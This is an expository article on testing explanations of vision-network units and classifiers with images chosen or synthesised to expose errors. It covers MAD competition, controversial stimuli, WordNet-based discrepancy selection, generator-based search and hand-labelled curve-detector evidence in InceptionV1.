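# Testing explanations of vision networks with images chosen to expose their errors

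## What an explanation of a vision network predicts

A vision network is a program that takes an image, as a grid of numbers, and returns numbers about it, usually a score for each category in a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". A training procedure, not a programmer, adjusts the network's millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the scores match the labels on a large collection of photographs. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the trained network does with an image, and many of their results are short descriptions, such as "this part of the network detects curves" or "this classifier relies on texture". Such a description can match the network's behavior on nearly every photograph and still be wrong. Researchers find the errors with images chosen or made to expose them.

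The network's first layer takes in the pixels, each later layer takes in the previous layer's output, and the last layer gives the category scores. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. Each neuron in InceptionV1 computes a weighted sum of the outputs of neurons in the previous layer, then sets the result to zero if it is negative, a step called rectification or ReLU. An earlier neuron excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

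A unit is any part of a network that gives one number for an image, and that number is its activation. The simplest unit is a single neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) also counts channels and directions as units. A channel is a set of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image, and a direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A feature is a property of the image that one can describe without mentioning the network, such as an edge at 45 degrees, a striped texture or a dog's head. Olah and colleagues, among others, also use the word for directions inside the network. A unit may not match a single feature. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle property that all three share.

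### An explanation as a second function

Oikarinen and colleagues propose that an explanation of a unit should approximate, in terms a person can understand, the function from the input to the unit's activation. Let f(x) be the activation on image x, and g(x) the activation that someone who knew only the explanation would predict. For "This unit detects curves", g is high for images with a curve and low for the rest. Defining g also requires deciding how faint the curve may be, whether its orientation matters, and what activation half a curve should give. An explanation that leaves these questions open is hard to show to be wrong, but that doesn't make it a better explanation. A whole classifier can be treated the same way, with f(x) as the score for a category or the category itself.

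A discriminating stimulus is an image on which the two functions differ by more than a stated margin ε:

|f(x) − g(x)| > ε

The margin is needed because no short description reproduces an activation exactly. The subtraction also requires g to be on the same scale as f, so in practice the tester first fits g to the activations on some ordinary images. Some explanations predict only which of two images will activate the unit more. Testing them requires a pair of images that f and g rank in opposite orders, again by more than ε.

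With two rival explanations, g₁ and g₂, the tester can, before running the network, look for images on which their predictions differ widely. Running the network on those images then shows which prediction was closer, or that both were wrong.

Almost any short explanation of a large network will have a discriminating stimulus, so finding one shows little. The size of the prediction error matters more, as does whether the image falls within the range the explanation was supposed to cover.

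### Why success on photographs is weak evidence

*Curve Detectors*, by Cammarata and colleagues, describes a unit in InceptionV1. Many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show clocks. Somebody who looked only at those photographs might conclude that the unit detects clocks, but the paper's other evidence points to curves. Both explanations predict a high activation for a photograph of a round clock, because its rim is curved. They make different predictions for a curve with no clock, such as a bare drawn arc, or a clock with no curve in it.

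A high score may be weak evidence for one explanation over another. Suppose two explanations each predict only whether a unit will be active, and they make the same prediction on 98 per cent of photographs. Their accuracies can then differ by at most two percentage points, whatever the unit does, so if one scores 95 per cent, the other scores at least 93. Only the remaining 2 per cent of photographs can distinguish the two explanations. If every photograph in the collection contains both features or neither, the collection cannot distinguish them at all, however large it is.

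Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, work through that extreme case with a translation model. Translating "the doctor" into Spanish requires choosing a gender, and they imagine a neuron whose activation determines whether the model chooses the masculine "el". In their toy training data, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from profession, or to males, in which case the neuron's role implies no bias. No sentence like those in the training data can distinguish these two explanations, but a sentence about a female doctor or a man in another job can.

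*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, makes the point more generally. It treats an explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler model used to answer a chosen set of questions about the network. A distribution over questions specifies which ones matter, and a discrepancy measure quantifies how wrong each answer is. Accuracy on photographs is the score for one such distribution, in which every question has the form "what does the unit do on this photograph?". Two surrogates can score equally well on that distribution and differ by any amount on another. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, because the data do not single out one model. Since more photographs of the same kind would not solve the problem, the tester has to change the questions, which for a claim about what activates a unit means changing the images.

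The very common practice of looking only at the photographs that activate a unit most makes matters worse. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that such examples give a correlational explanation, not a causal one. They cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which human annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the top examples came from.

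### A worked example with two edges

Suppose that only two things about an image matter to a unit: the strength a of an edge at its preferred orientation, and the strength b of an edge that crosses it. The explanation is that the response follows a. In fact the unit computes

f = a / (1 + a + b)

so that the crossing edge suppresses the response. Suppose also that the tester's photographs all have b = 1. On those, the curve g = a / (2 + a), which mentions only the preferred edge, fits the unit perfectly.

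| a | b | Prediction from a alone | Activation of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

When b = 1, the explanation correctly predicts the images' activations and their ranking. Its prediction is 0.17 too low for (a = 2, b = 0) and 0.27 too high for (a = 3, b = 5). Both errors exceed the margin of 0.1, so both images are discriminating stimuli. The explanation also ranks these two images in the wrong order, because the one with the stronger preferred edge produces half the activation of the other.

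Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by 1 + b shows when this happens. The activation depends only on the ratio a / (1 + b), and rises with it. Going from a = 2 to a = 3 multiplies the top of the ratio by 1.5, so the ranking holds until 1 + b has also grown by a factor of 1.5. If b starts at 1, it reaches that point at b = 2, where the activation is again 3/6 = 0.50.

Photographs with more variety in b might still not have exposed the error. If b varied widely across a collection but always equaled a, as it might if both edges came from the same grid-like objects, the unit's activation would be a / (1 + 2a). This still rises with a, so the explanation would rank every photograph correctly. The rival explanation that the response follows the *crossing* edge would also rank them all correctly, even though that edge only ever lowers the unit's activation.

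There are four main ways to get images in which such features appear separately. An experimenter can draw them, with exact control over each property, though the result may look nothing like a photograph. Searching a large collection can turn up the rare photographs in which one feature appears without the other. Gradient synthesis changes the pixels of a starting image step by step, each time in the direction that most increases a chosen quantity, such as a unit's activation or the disagreement between two models. An image generator can produce a realistic picture from a written request, such as "a clock with a square face", but the experimenter has less control over what else appears in it.

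### The argument for falsifiable interpretability

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) makes the fullest case that explanations should be open to failure. It argues that the field relied too heavily on intuition, and that researchers look at a striking heatmap or synthesised image, feel that the network now makes sense, and never write down a claim that an experiment could refute. The workshop version opens with Karl Popper's warning that "if we are uncritical we shall always find what we want".

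Their first example is the saliency map, a heatmap that is supposed to mark the parts of an image that mattered most to the network's decision. In a 2018 experiment, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced all of a network's weights with random ones and computed the maps again. Many of the methods gave nearly the same maps as before, and in many cases the maps resembled the output of a plain edge detector, which has no access to the network. This undermines those methods because a map that would look the same for any network predicts nothing about this one. The dead salmon in the 2025 title refers to a similar problem in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of comparisons, still identified brain regions that appeared to predict emotion.

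The other example concerns single units. Leavitt and Morcos retell a thought experiment by Ferenc Huszár about a neuron that responds to images of random static. A procedure that synthesises the "optimal" image for that neuron may produce a plain grey square. Grey is the average of all static, but no actual sample of static looks like it, so anyone who took the square to show what the neuron responds to would be badly wrong.

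They also question whether units that respond selectively to one class of image matter to the network. Morcos and colleagues had found in 2018 that networks with more class-selective units generalised no better, and perhaps worse. Leavitt and Morcos then trained networks under a penalty on class selectivity and found that selectivity was largely unnecessary and that reducing it could even improve performance. They also report studies in which removing selective units did more harm than removing others. All this evidence concerns what a unit contributes to the output, not whether "this unit responds to dogs" correctly predicts the unit's activation. A g(x) that predicted the activation perfectly could still describe a unit that later layers ignore.

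In its most practical part, the paper rewrites one hypothesis several times. The first version is "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network), which no result could contradict. The next predicts that such neurons exist, which is testable but not very informative. A better one predicts that removing them will lower accuracy. The strongest predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons, and predicts what the same kind of experiment will show if the rival is right. Including the rival makes this version stronger because the two hypotheses predict different outcomes for the experiment, just as they would for a discriminating stimulus.

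Later work has mostly agreed and set a stricter standard. Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers have often conflated hypotheses with conclusions, and they say that validating a hypothesis comes down to whether it makes good predictions about the network. Lee and colleagues think that methods that intervene on a network's internals come closer to the 2020 standard than heatmaps did, but they complain that several different features can appear to control the same behaviour. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make a related distinction between causal relevance and causal role. Switching a component off may show that it matters, but the result may fit several accounts of what the component does, so they want researchers to design interventions for which those accounts predict different results.

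If every short explanation of a vision network fails on some image, then Popper's standard, taken literally, makes them all false and can't distinguish better ones from worse. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* pragmatically treats explanations as models that are useful for some questions and not for others. That seems right for vision networks, provided that the author states the explanation's range of images and margin before the test, because adding them afterwards could make any explanation pass.

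### Three claims that a test may address

"This unit detects curves" makes more than one claim, and an image that tests one may be useless for testing another. *Curve Detectors* distinguishes three claims that matter for any unit, which it calls causality, generality and purity.

Causality is the claim that the feature itself produces the response, rather than something that usually appears with it. The clock problem concerns causality. One can test this claim by changing the feature while keeping what usually appears with it fixed, or by changing those other things while keeping the feature fixed. Causality holds in the two-edge example because raising a with b fixed always raises the activation.

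Generality is the claim that the response holds across versions of the feature. Curves, for example, can vary in radius, colour, brightness and texture. The two-edge explanation fails on generality because a preferred edge is still a preferred edge when other edges cross it, but the unit's response changes. At a = 3, the response is 0.75 with no crossing edge and 0.33 with a crossing edge of strength 5.

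Purity is the claim that nothing else activates the unit. It is false for the neuron that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs if the explanation names only one of the three. It is true for the two-edge unit, whose activation is zero without a preferred edge, regardless of the crossing edge. An explanation can therefore correctly name a feature as the only cause of a response and still rank images in the wrong order.

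A small example from Oikarinen and colleagues shows how a description can do well on generality but badly on purity, or the reverse. It has six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that is active only for pets. The description "dog" does well on generality because both dogs activate the unit, but one of the three active pictures shows a cat. "Animal" has the opposite fault, because all three active pictures show animals but the three other animals don't activate the unit. A person who sees only the active pictures will find no fault with "animal". "Pet" does well on both measures. But if every pet wore a collar and none of the other animals did, "collar" would do equally well, and no score computed from these six pictures could reveal the mistake, which would take a picture of a dog without a collar or a bear with one.

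Purity is also the hardest of the three to establish. No finite set of images can prove it, because a single strong response to an unrelated image would refute it, and that image may be one nobody thought to try. Olah and colleagues gave seven separate lines of evidence for their curve detectors, but they acknowledge that some other kind of image might still activate these units. They argue that such images would have to be rare or have a weaker effect.

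## Images synthesised to make two models disagree

The most direct way to get an image that discriminates between two accounts is to have a computer synthesise one. Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, developed this method for models of human perception, which predict, for example, how much contrast a person will see in an image. They argued that no fixed collection of images can cover the space of possible images, because an image of N pixels is a point in N dimensions, and putting one image in each orthant, the N-dimensional version of a quadrant, would take 2^N images.

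MAD competition needs far fewer images. The experimenter changes a starting image to raise one model's response as far as possible while keeping the other's fixed, then returns to the starting image and lowers the first model's response instead. Swapping the models' roles gives a second pair of images. The images in each pair are equal according to the model whose response was fixed and as different as possible according to the other. People then pick the image in each pair that has more of the quality being modelled. If they find the choice easy, the model whose response was fixed is wrong.

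Wang and Simoncelli illustrate this with a bright square on a darker background. One model takes perceived contrast to be the difference between the two luminances, and the other takes it to be that difference divided by the background's luminance. If the screen can show luminances from 10 to 100, and the starting image has a background of 20 and a square of 40, the method gives these four images:

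| Image | Background | Square | Difference model | Ratio model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 40 | 20 | 1.00 |
| Difference fixed, ratio highest | 10 | 30 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Difference fixed, ratio lowest | 80 | 100 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Ratio fixed, difference highest | 50 | 100 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Ratio fixed, difference lowest | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1.00 |

If people see much more contrast in the 10-and-30 image than in the 80-and-100 image, that result refutes the difference model. Similarly, a large difference in perceived contrast between the 50-and-100 and 10-and-20 images would refute the ratio model.

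### The projected-gradient step

With two luminances, one can solve for these images on paper. With thousands of pixels the computer has to search, and it uses gradients. The gradient of a model at an image is a list with one number per pixel, giving how fast the model's response rises as that pixel gets brighter. Let y be the current image, G₁ the gradient of the model to be held fixed, and G₂ the gradient of the model to be pushed. Following G₂ directly would usually change both responses, so the method first removes the part of G₂ that lies along G₁:

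G = G₂ − [(G₂ · G₁) / (G₁ · G₁)] G₁

It then takes a small step, y′ = y + λG, or the opposite step to lower the other model's response. The images that produce the same response in the fixed model usually form a curved surface, so a straight step moves slightly off it. Adding νG₁′ to y′ corrects this, where G₁′ is the fixed model's gradient at y′ and ν is chosen to bring that model's response back to its original value.

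In the contrast example at (20, 40), the difference model has the gradient G₁ = (−1, 1) and the ratio model has G₂ = (−0.1, 0.05). G₂ · G₁ is 0.15 and G₁ · G₁ is 2, so the method subtracts 0.075 times G₁ from G₂, which leaves (−0.025, −0.025). Both luminances fall by the same amount, which keeps their difference at 20 and raises the ratio. Repeating the step leads to the 10-and-30 image in the table.

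Wang and Simoncelli used the search to compare two formulas for how much an image has deteriorated from the original. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between pixels. The structural similarity index compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches. Wang and Simoncelli added noise to ten photographs at ten levels and synthesised two pairs of images from each noisy version, making 200 pairs. Five people, one of them an author, judged every pair twice. At low noise, the images in a pair looked the same. At medium and high noise, people could tell apart the images with equal mean squared error much more reliably than those with equal structural similarity. This result favours structural similarity. But some images that it scored as equal had visibly different kinds of damage, and at high noise the observers disagreed about which was worse.

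### Controversial stimuli

MAD competition suits models that return a single number. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, extended the idea to classifiers and changed both models' outputs at once, in opposite directions, instead of holding one fixed. A controversial stimulus is an image that two models confidently put in different categories. They were comparing networks as models of human vision, so they used people's judgements to decide between them. No one can agree with both models about such an image, so any answer counts against at least one of them.

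For models A and B and target categories y_a and y_b, the score of an image x is

c(x) = min{ p_A(y_a), 1 − p_A(y_b), p_B(y_b), 1 − p_B(y_a) }

where p_A(y_a) is the probability that A assigns to the presence of y_a in the image. Suppose that A should report a 7 and B a 3. Then p_A(y_a) is high if A reports a 7, and 1 − p_A(y_b) is high if A does not report a 3 as well. Likewise p_B(y_b) is high if B reports a 3, and 1 − p_B(y_a) is high if B reports no 7. Because the score is the smallest of the four, it can be high only if all four are.

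The score needs the terms with a minus sign because each model had a separate yes-or-no output for every category. Golan and colleagues chose this design because a person can see two digits in an image, or none. If both models gave probability 0.9 to a 3 and 0.9 to a 7, they would agree completely, but the smaller of p_A(7) and p_B(3) would still be 0.9. The terms with a minus sign bring the full score down to 0.1.

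The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise the score. A plain minimum is awkward to climb, because only its smallest term has any influence at a given moment. The search therefore works with logits, the models' raw outputs before a sigmoid function squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. Reversing the sign of a logit turns p into 1 − p, so the four terms become two logits and two negated logits. Calling these t₁ to t₄, the search climbs

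−log Σ exp(−α tᵢ)

which is a smooth stand-in for the minimum. Every term influences it, the smallest most of all, and α controls how much more. For two terms with values 1 and 2, the smaller gets 73 per cent of the weight at α = 1 and over 99.99 per cent at α = 10. Golan and colleagues ran the search to convergence at α = 1, then continued from the same image at 10 and at 100.

If the finished image scored below 0.85, they tried again from new noise, up to five times. They accepted any image that reached 0.75, which means each model gave at least 75 per cent to its own target and at most 25 per cent to the other's. One image, shown in stages, took 373 steps. Some combinations of models and digits never reached the threshold.

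Starting from noise is convenient, and it also means that any digit in the final image came from the models. An image that started as a photograph may keep recognisable parts that neither model used.

### What thirty people saw in the digits

The first experiment used nine models and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Most were discriminative, meaning they learned only to map images to labels. Two of these had undergone adversarial training, in which the training images include small changes designed to fool the network. CapsuleNet Recon redraws the image as each digit in turn and classifies it by how well each version matches the original. The last two models were generative, meaning they estimate how likely the image would be as an example of each digit. Gaussian KDE does this by comparing the image's pixels with stored examples, and ABS uses a separate network for each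 digit.

Nine models make 36 pairs, and two different digits can be assigned to each pair in 90 ways. From the images for each pair, Golan and colleagues chose the set of 20 with the highest total score in which each digit was a target twice for each model. They added 100 ordinary images to the resulting 720 synthetic ones. Thirty people viewed all 820 online, without feedback because there were no right answers. For each image, they used a five-point scale from 0 to 100 per cent to rate how likely it was that each of the ten digits was present.

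Each observer therefore produced 8,200 ratings, and each model 8,200 probabilities to compare with them. The table gives the correlations, averaged over observers.

| Digit model | Kind | Synthetic images | Ordinary images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small VGG | Discriminative | 0.434 | 0.919 | 0.516 |
| Small VGG− | Discriminative, non-digits added in training | 0.498 | 0.918 | 0.592 |
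| Predictive coding network | Discriminative, recurrent | 0.490 | 0.921 | 0.567 |
| CapsuleNet | Discriminative, recurrent | 0.439 | 0.921 | 0.541 |
| Madry ℓ∞ | Adversarially trained | 0.459 | 0.890 | 0.538 |
| Madry ℓ2 | Adversarially trained | 0.565 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| CapsuleNet Recon | Reconstruction | 0.566 | 0.912 | 0.643 |
| Gaussian KDE | Generative | 0.621 | 0.675 | 0.632 |
| ABS | Generative | 0.671 | 0.779 | 0.699 |

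On the ordinary digits, the correlations for the top four models are within 0.003 of one another, and the two generative models come last. On the synthetic images, the correlations for the same nine models range from 0.434 to 0.671, and the generative models come first. CapsuleNet ties for the best correlation on ordinary digits but has the second worst on synthetic images. Synthetic images make up 88 per cent of the full set, so they largely determine the overall ranking, which would change with a different mixture.

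The images show why the discriminative models did badly. When Golan and colleagues synthesised an image to make two of these models disagree, one would confidently detect a 3 and the other a 7 where a person saw no digit, which is evidence against both. When they paired a discriminative model with ABS, the image almost always looked like the digit that ABS was meant to detect. Training on images without digits did not eliminate this failure. Four fifths of small VGG−'s training images were scrambled digits, letters and scraps of photographs, and it still detected digits in unrecognisable images, although its correlation on the synthetic set was somewhat better than that of small VGG.

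No model could have reached a correlation of 1, because the observers disagreed with one another and a model gives only one set of answers. Golan and colleagues therefore estimated the highest correlation a model could achieve. They got a lower limit by predicting each observer's ratings from the average of the other 29, and an upper limit by computing the single set of predictions that correlates best with all the observers. All nine models fell significantly short of even the lower limit.

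### The same test on small photographs

The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, horse and truck. Seven models formed 21 pairs, and participants saw 420 images synthesised for these pairs along with 60 ordinary ones. Golan and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with new images and 30 new people each time, and got almost identical results.

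| Photograph model | Kind | Synthetic images | Ordinary images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, fine-tuned | Discriminative | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.302 |
| Wide-Resnet | Discriminative | 0.162 | 0.795 | 0.268 |
| Predictive coding network | Discriminative, recurrent | 0.208 | 0.812 | 0.274 |
| Engstrom ℓ∞ | Adversarially trained | 0.340 | 0.696 | 0.387 |
| Engstrom ℓ2 | Adversarially trained | 0.337 | 0.622 | 0.373 |
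| Gaussian KDE | Generative | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.114 |
| JEM-20 | Discriminative and generative | 0.351 | 0.827 | 0.434 |

JEM-20, which learned both to classify images and to estimate how likely they are, did best overall, but again no model reached the lower limit. JEM-20 has the same architecture as Wide-Resnet, so the gap between 0.434 and 0.268 must come from either its training or the 20 rounds of refinement it applies to each image before classifying it. On the synthetic images alone, its lead over the adversarially trained models was not significant. Gaussian KDE, which was second only to ABS on the synthetic digits, was the worst model here.

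The instructions and incentives given to participants make these numbers harder to interpret. In pilot runs, some people rated every category at zero for any image that was not a photograph. To prevent this, Golan and colleagues told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, asked them to give at least 25 per cent to anything they were reminded of, and offered a bonus for detecting hard objects. Without these measures, some participants would have called the images empty, so a model that correctly detected no category in such an image could lose credit.

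### Putting an explanation in place of a model

These experiments used people as judges because the aim was to predict human vision. A network's own response determines whether an explanation fits that network.

Suppose that the activation of a unit and the prediction of an explanation g are both on a scale from 0, inactive, to 1, fully active. Call the activation p_f(x) and the prediction p_g(x). There are then only two categories, "active" and "inactive", whose probabilities add up to 1. Let the explanation take the place of model A with the target "active", and the unit that of model B with the target "inactive". The terms p_A(y_a) and 1 − p_A(y_b) both come to p_g, and the terms p_B(y_b) and 1 − p_B(y_a) both come to 1 − p_f. The score shrinks to

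c(x) = min{ p_g(x), 1 − p_f(x) }

A high value means that the explanation predicts a response but the unit does not respond, which is a failure of generality. Exchanging the targets gives min{ p_f(x), 1 − p_g(x) }, which is high when the unit responds to an image for which the explanation predicts no response, a failure of purity. Golan and colleagues describe an adversarial example as an image that is controversial between a model and an oracle that defines the correct answer. Here the unit is the oracle and the explanation is the model under attack.

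A search that can use the unit's gradients finds failures of an explanation almost too easily, because networks are known to be very sensitive to small patterns of pixels that mean nothing to a person. It is fairer to synthesise images on which two rival explanations disagree and to run the network only on the finished images, so that its quirks don't influence which images are used to test the explanations.

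MAD competition can also be adapted, and it gives a more informative number. The adapted method holds the explanation's prediction, g, fixed while synthesising one image that maximises the unit's activation and another that minimises it. Any rule that predicts the activation from g alone must give the same value for both images, so on at least one of them its error is at least half the difference between the two activations. In the earlier example with two crossing edges, the unit computed a / (1 + a + b) and the explanation included only a. With a held at 2, raising b from 0 to 5 lowers the activation from 0.67 to 0.25, so any function of a alone is wrong by at least about 0.21 on one of the two images.

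Both adaptations need an explanation that a computer can evaluate from pixels. The statement "this unit detects curves" has no gradient, so somebody has to write a program that measures curves or train a second network to recognise them. The search may then find a weakness in that detector instead of an error in the explanation. A person can check for this afterwards by looking at whether the image contains a curve.

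Unlike the MAD version, this score needs f and g to be on a common scale, as does the subtraction f(x) − g(x). Because many networks are overconfident, Golan and colleagues adjusted each model's logits by a slope and an intercept, which they fitted on ordinary images in the digit experiment. This adjustment matters a good deal when g is an explanation, because if p_g never rises above 0.7 afterwards, no image can reach a threshold of 0.75, however the unit responds.

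A failed search is weak evidence that the explanation is right. The two accounts may agree everywhere, or the search may have stopped at an image that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists elsewhere. Wang and Simoncelli warn that a negative result may therefore mean nothing, while a positive result stands however the search found it. It helps to restart from different noise and to check that the search can drive each account separately to a confident response. If it can't, the optimisation has failed and the lack of disagreement shows nothing. A failed search does support the narrower claim that this method, with this many starts, found no image with a score above the threshold.

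### Choosing the images instead of making them

Searching existing images for ones that make two models disagree needs no gradients. In *Group MAD Competition*, Ma and co-workers built a database of 94,880 distorted images and selected the pairs that best separated 16 image-quality models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) applied the same approach to classifiers in *I Am Going MAD*, calling it maximum discrepancy competition. They collected 168,000 unlabelled photographs from Flickr and ran eleven classifiers on all of them. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they took the photographs on which both had a confidence of at least 0.8 and kept the 30 on which the two answers were furthest apart.

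They measured "furthest apart" on WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, by adding up the weights of the links between the two answers, with links near the top weighted more heavily. By this measure a drake and an American coot, both water birds, are 0.0037 apart, while a fountain and a church are 0.0859 apart. Five graduate students then judged, yes or no, whether each of the 1,650 photographs contained what each classifier had reported.

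Exactly one classifier was right in 53.5 per cent of the most extreme disagreements, and both were wrong in 13.6 per cent. In the remaining 32.9 per cent both were right, usually because the photograph contained two things, such as guacamole in a mortar. Testing an explanation can also produce disagreements that are not errors, when a unit and a curve detector respond to different objects in one crowded picture.

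The resulting ranking of the classifiers mostly matched their ranking by ordinary accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.89. However, VGG16BN and ResNet34 came ninth and eleventh out of eleven, although their accuracies on ImageNet, the large photograph collection on which they were trained, are almost equal at 73.36 and 73.31 per cent. Wang and colleagues also found confident answers that seemed to rest on the surroundings, such as "snorkel" for an underwater scene. A photograph like that tests an explanation as well as a classifier, because it refutes the claim that the "snorkel" score depends on a snorkel being in the picture.

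Selecting images from a collection keeps them natural, and a larger collection doesn't require more labelling. But selection can't find what nobody has photographed, so the experimenter has to synthesise an image to separate features that always occur together.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, tried to get the benefits of both by searching among the pictures that an image generator can make. They used Stable Diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture in a series of steps, guided by text. With a sampling method that adds no further randomness, the starting noise and the numerical encoding of the text completely determine the picture. The search can therefore trace the effect of a change in either one through to the classifiers, and adjust both to raise

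p₁(y) − p₂(y)

the difference between the probabilities that two classifiers give to one category y. This asks for less than the controversial-stimulus score does. The second classifier only has to miss y, and needn't be confident of anything else.

Augustin and colleagues started from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by a category name, and searched for generated images on which an ordinary ImageNet classifier disagreed with CLIP, a network that matches images to text and can classify an image by comparing it with the categories' names. The search produced a plain waffle that CLIP classified as a waffle iron, a stone bridge that it classified as a steel arch bridge, and an ordinary spoon on a wooden table that it classified as a wooden spoon. CLIP was apparently responding to parts of the name. They then looked for real photographs of similar scenes in LAION-5B, a huge collection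 of images from the web, and found that CLIP made the same mistakes on those. This check matters because invisible traces left by the generator might have caused the errors on the generated images.

Augustin and colleagues chose Stable Diffusion as the generator because changing pixels freely tends to produce adversarial patterns. This choice also limits their search to images that Stable Diffusion can generate.

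### The objection that the images are unnatural

Many controversial stimuli look like coloured static, unlike anything in the networks' training data, so a failure on one may not matter. Wang and Simoncelli acknowledge this about their own method, noting that when the images are highly unnatural, a failure might be a reason to narrow the range of images a model is meant to cover instead of rejecting the model.

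Golan and colleagues reply that ordinary images are too lenient a test. They imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with their phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. This network would agree with people on nearly every photograph in the collection. They add that their search does not aim for strange images, and would tend to produce natural-looking ones if two models differed mostly on those. They do not propose giving up ordinary images, since the models rank differently on the two kinds and each kind shows something that the other misses.

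The digit results support the first of these points, because ordinary digits barely separated models that the synthetic ones separated easily. The same difficulty arises with sounds. Skrill (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness*, reports that ordinary and adversarially trained networks predict nearly identical brain responses to natural sounds.

There is also some evidence that the images don't have to be strange to be useful. In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) confined the search to a 3D face generator and kept each of its settings within two standard deviations of the average face. They compared how well six networks predicted how different two faces look to people. With randomly chosen faces, and with faces chosen to cover an even range of differences, no network was significantly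 better than all the rest. With faces synthesised to make the networks disagree, one network beat the other five, and did so again on a second synthesised set. However, that network had learned to recover the settings of the same generator, so the choice of images may have favoured it. Golan, Guo and colleagues also caution that such images magnify the differences between models, so the scores are useful for comparing models but not as absolute grades.

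Whether a synthetic image can refute an explanation depends on the explanation's scope. If it describes what a unit computes, as in "the activation is a weighted sum of these edges", it applies to every grid of pixels, so static can refute it as well as a photograph can. An explanation such as "in photographs, this unit responds to curves" applies only to photographs. A synthetic counterexample suggests where it might fail, but the tester still has to find photographs that show the same failure, as Augustin and colleagues did with their bridges and spoons.

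## Curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues studied curves partly because they are easy to draw, which lets an experimenter test claims about them without a gradient search. Researchers disagreed about whether the neurons of a vision network respond to features that a person can describe. Many doubted reports of eye or car detectors, but most accepted that the first layers contain edge detectors, and curves are only slightly more complex than edges.

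They studied unit 3b:379 most closely. This is channel 379 in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. They claim that it detects curves of one orientation across a wide range of radii, whatever their colour, brightness or texture, and that its activation falls gradually as the curve turns away from that orientation. Orientation runs through a full 360 degrees, because an arc that bulges upwards differs from one that bulges downwards. The unit belongs to a family of ten in the same layer, each with its own preferred orientation. Olah and colleagues put the radius of the curves at around 60 pixels. They also mention two smaller preferences, for different colours on the two sides of the curve and for short lines at right angles to it.

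### Photographs labelled by hand

Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's activations. He took a fixed number of images from each range of activations, because a plain random sample would have contained almost no strong ones. He labeled an image a "curve" if it had a curve of roughly the preferred orientation across most of its width, and an "imperfect curve" if that curve had a clear defect, such as being too flat. The other two labels were "unrelated", for images without a curve, and "opposing curve", for curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

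The labels matched the activations well. Strong activations came almost entirely from curves, and weaker ones more often from imperfect curves. The lowest values before rectification came from opposing curves. These labels are better evidence than a gallery of the photographs with the highest activations, because they cover the whole range of activations and the labeller could not adjust his judgement to fit them.

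However, many images that activated the unit had the label "unrelated". Cammarata and colleagues examined these with attribution, multiplying each of the previous layer's outputs by its weight to get its exact contribution to the unit's value before rectification. They then synthesised an image to activate the earlier units that had contributed most. Many of these images showed faint curves that the labeller had missed. After looking at so many curves, he had also begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there. Cammarata and colleagues suggest the unit detects curves better than a person does in such cases.

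That may be true, but the argument makes the claim harder to refute. Many of the earlier units that feed 3b:379 themselves respond to curves, so an image synthesised from them may well show a curve even if the photograph has none. A fairer check would be to have a second person label enlarged copies of the disputed photographs without seeing the activations or the synthesised images.

### How much of the activation comes from curves

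The unit is inactive most of the time. It has a positive activation in only about 11 per cent of cases, and most of those activations are weak. Cammarata and colleagues found that the positive values fall off roughly exponentially, which has an odd consequence. If the average positive activation is s, the share of active cases above a level t is

e^(−t/s)

while the share of the unit's total activation that those cases supply is

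(1 + t/s) e^(−t/s)

Activations above three times the average would make up 5 per cent of the cases in which the unit fires, or about half a per cent of all cases, but would supply 20 per cent of its output.

The labels are most reliable for strong activations. Counting every image equally would make the unit look like a poor curve detector, because most of the images labelled as curves activated it weakly or not at all. This is partly because inactive cases are so common that even a low rate of labelling mistakes produces many false curves. Suppose a labeller sees a million images, 5,000 of which activate the unit strongly and contain curves. If the labeller mistakenly calls 1% of the others curves, there will be nearly 10,000 false curves and 5,000 real ones. Cammarata and colleagues did not publish a precision-recall curve, a standard plot of a detector's errors, because labelling mistakes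 of this kind would dominate it.

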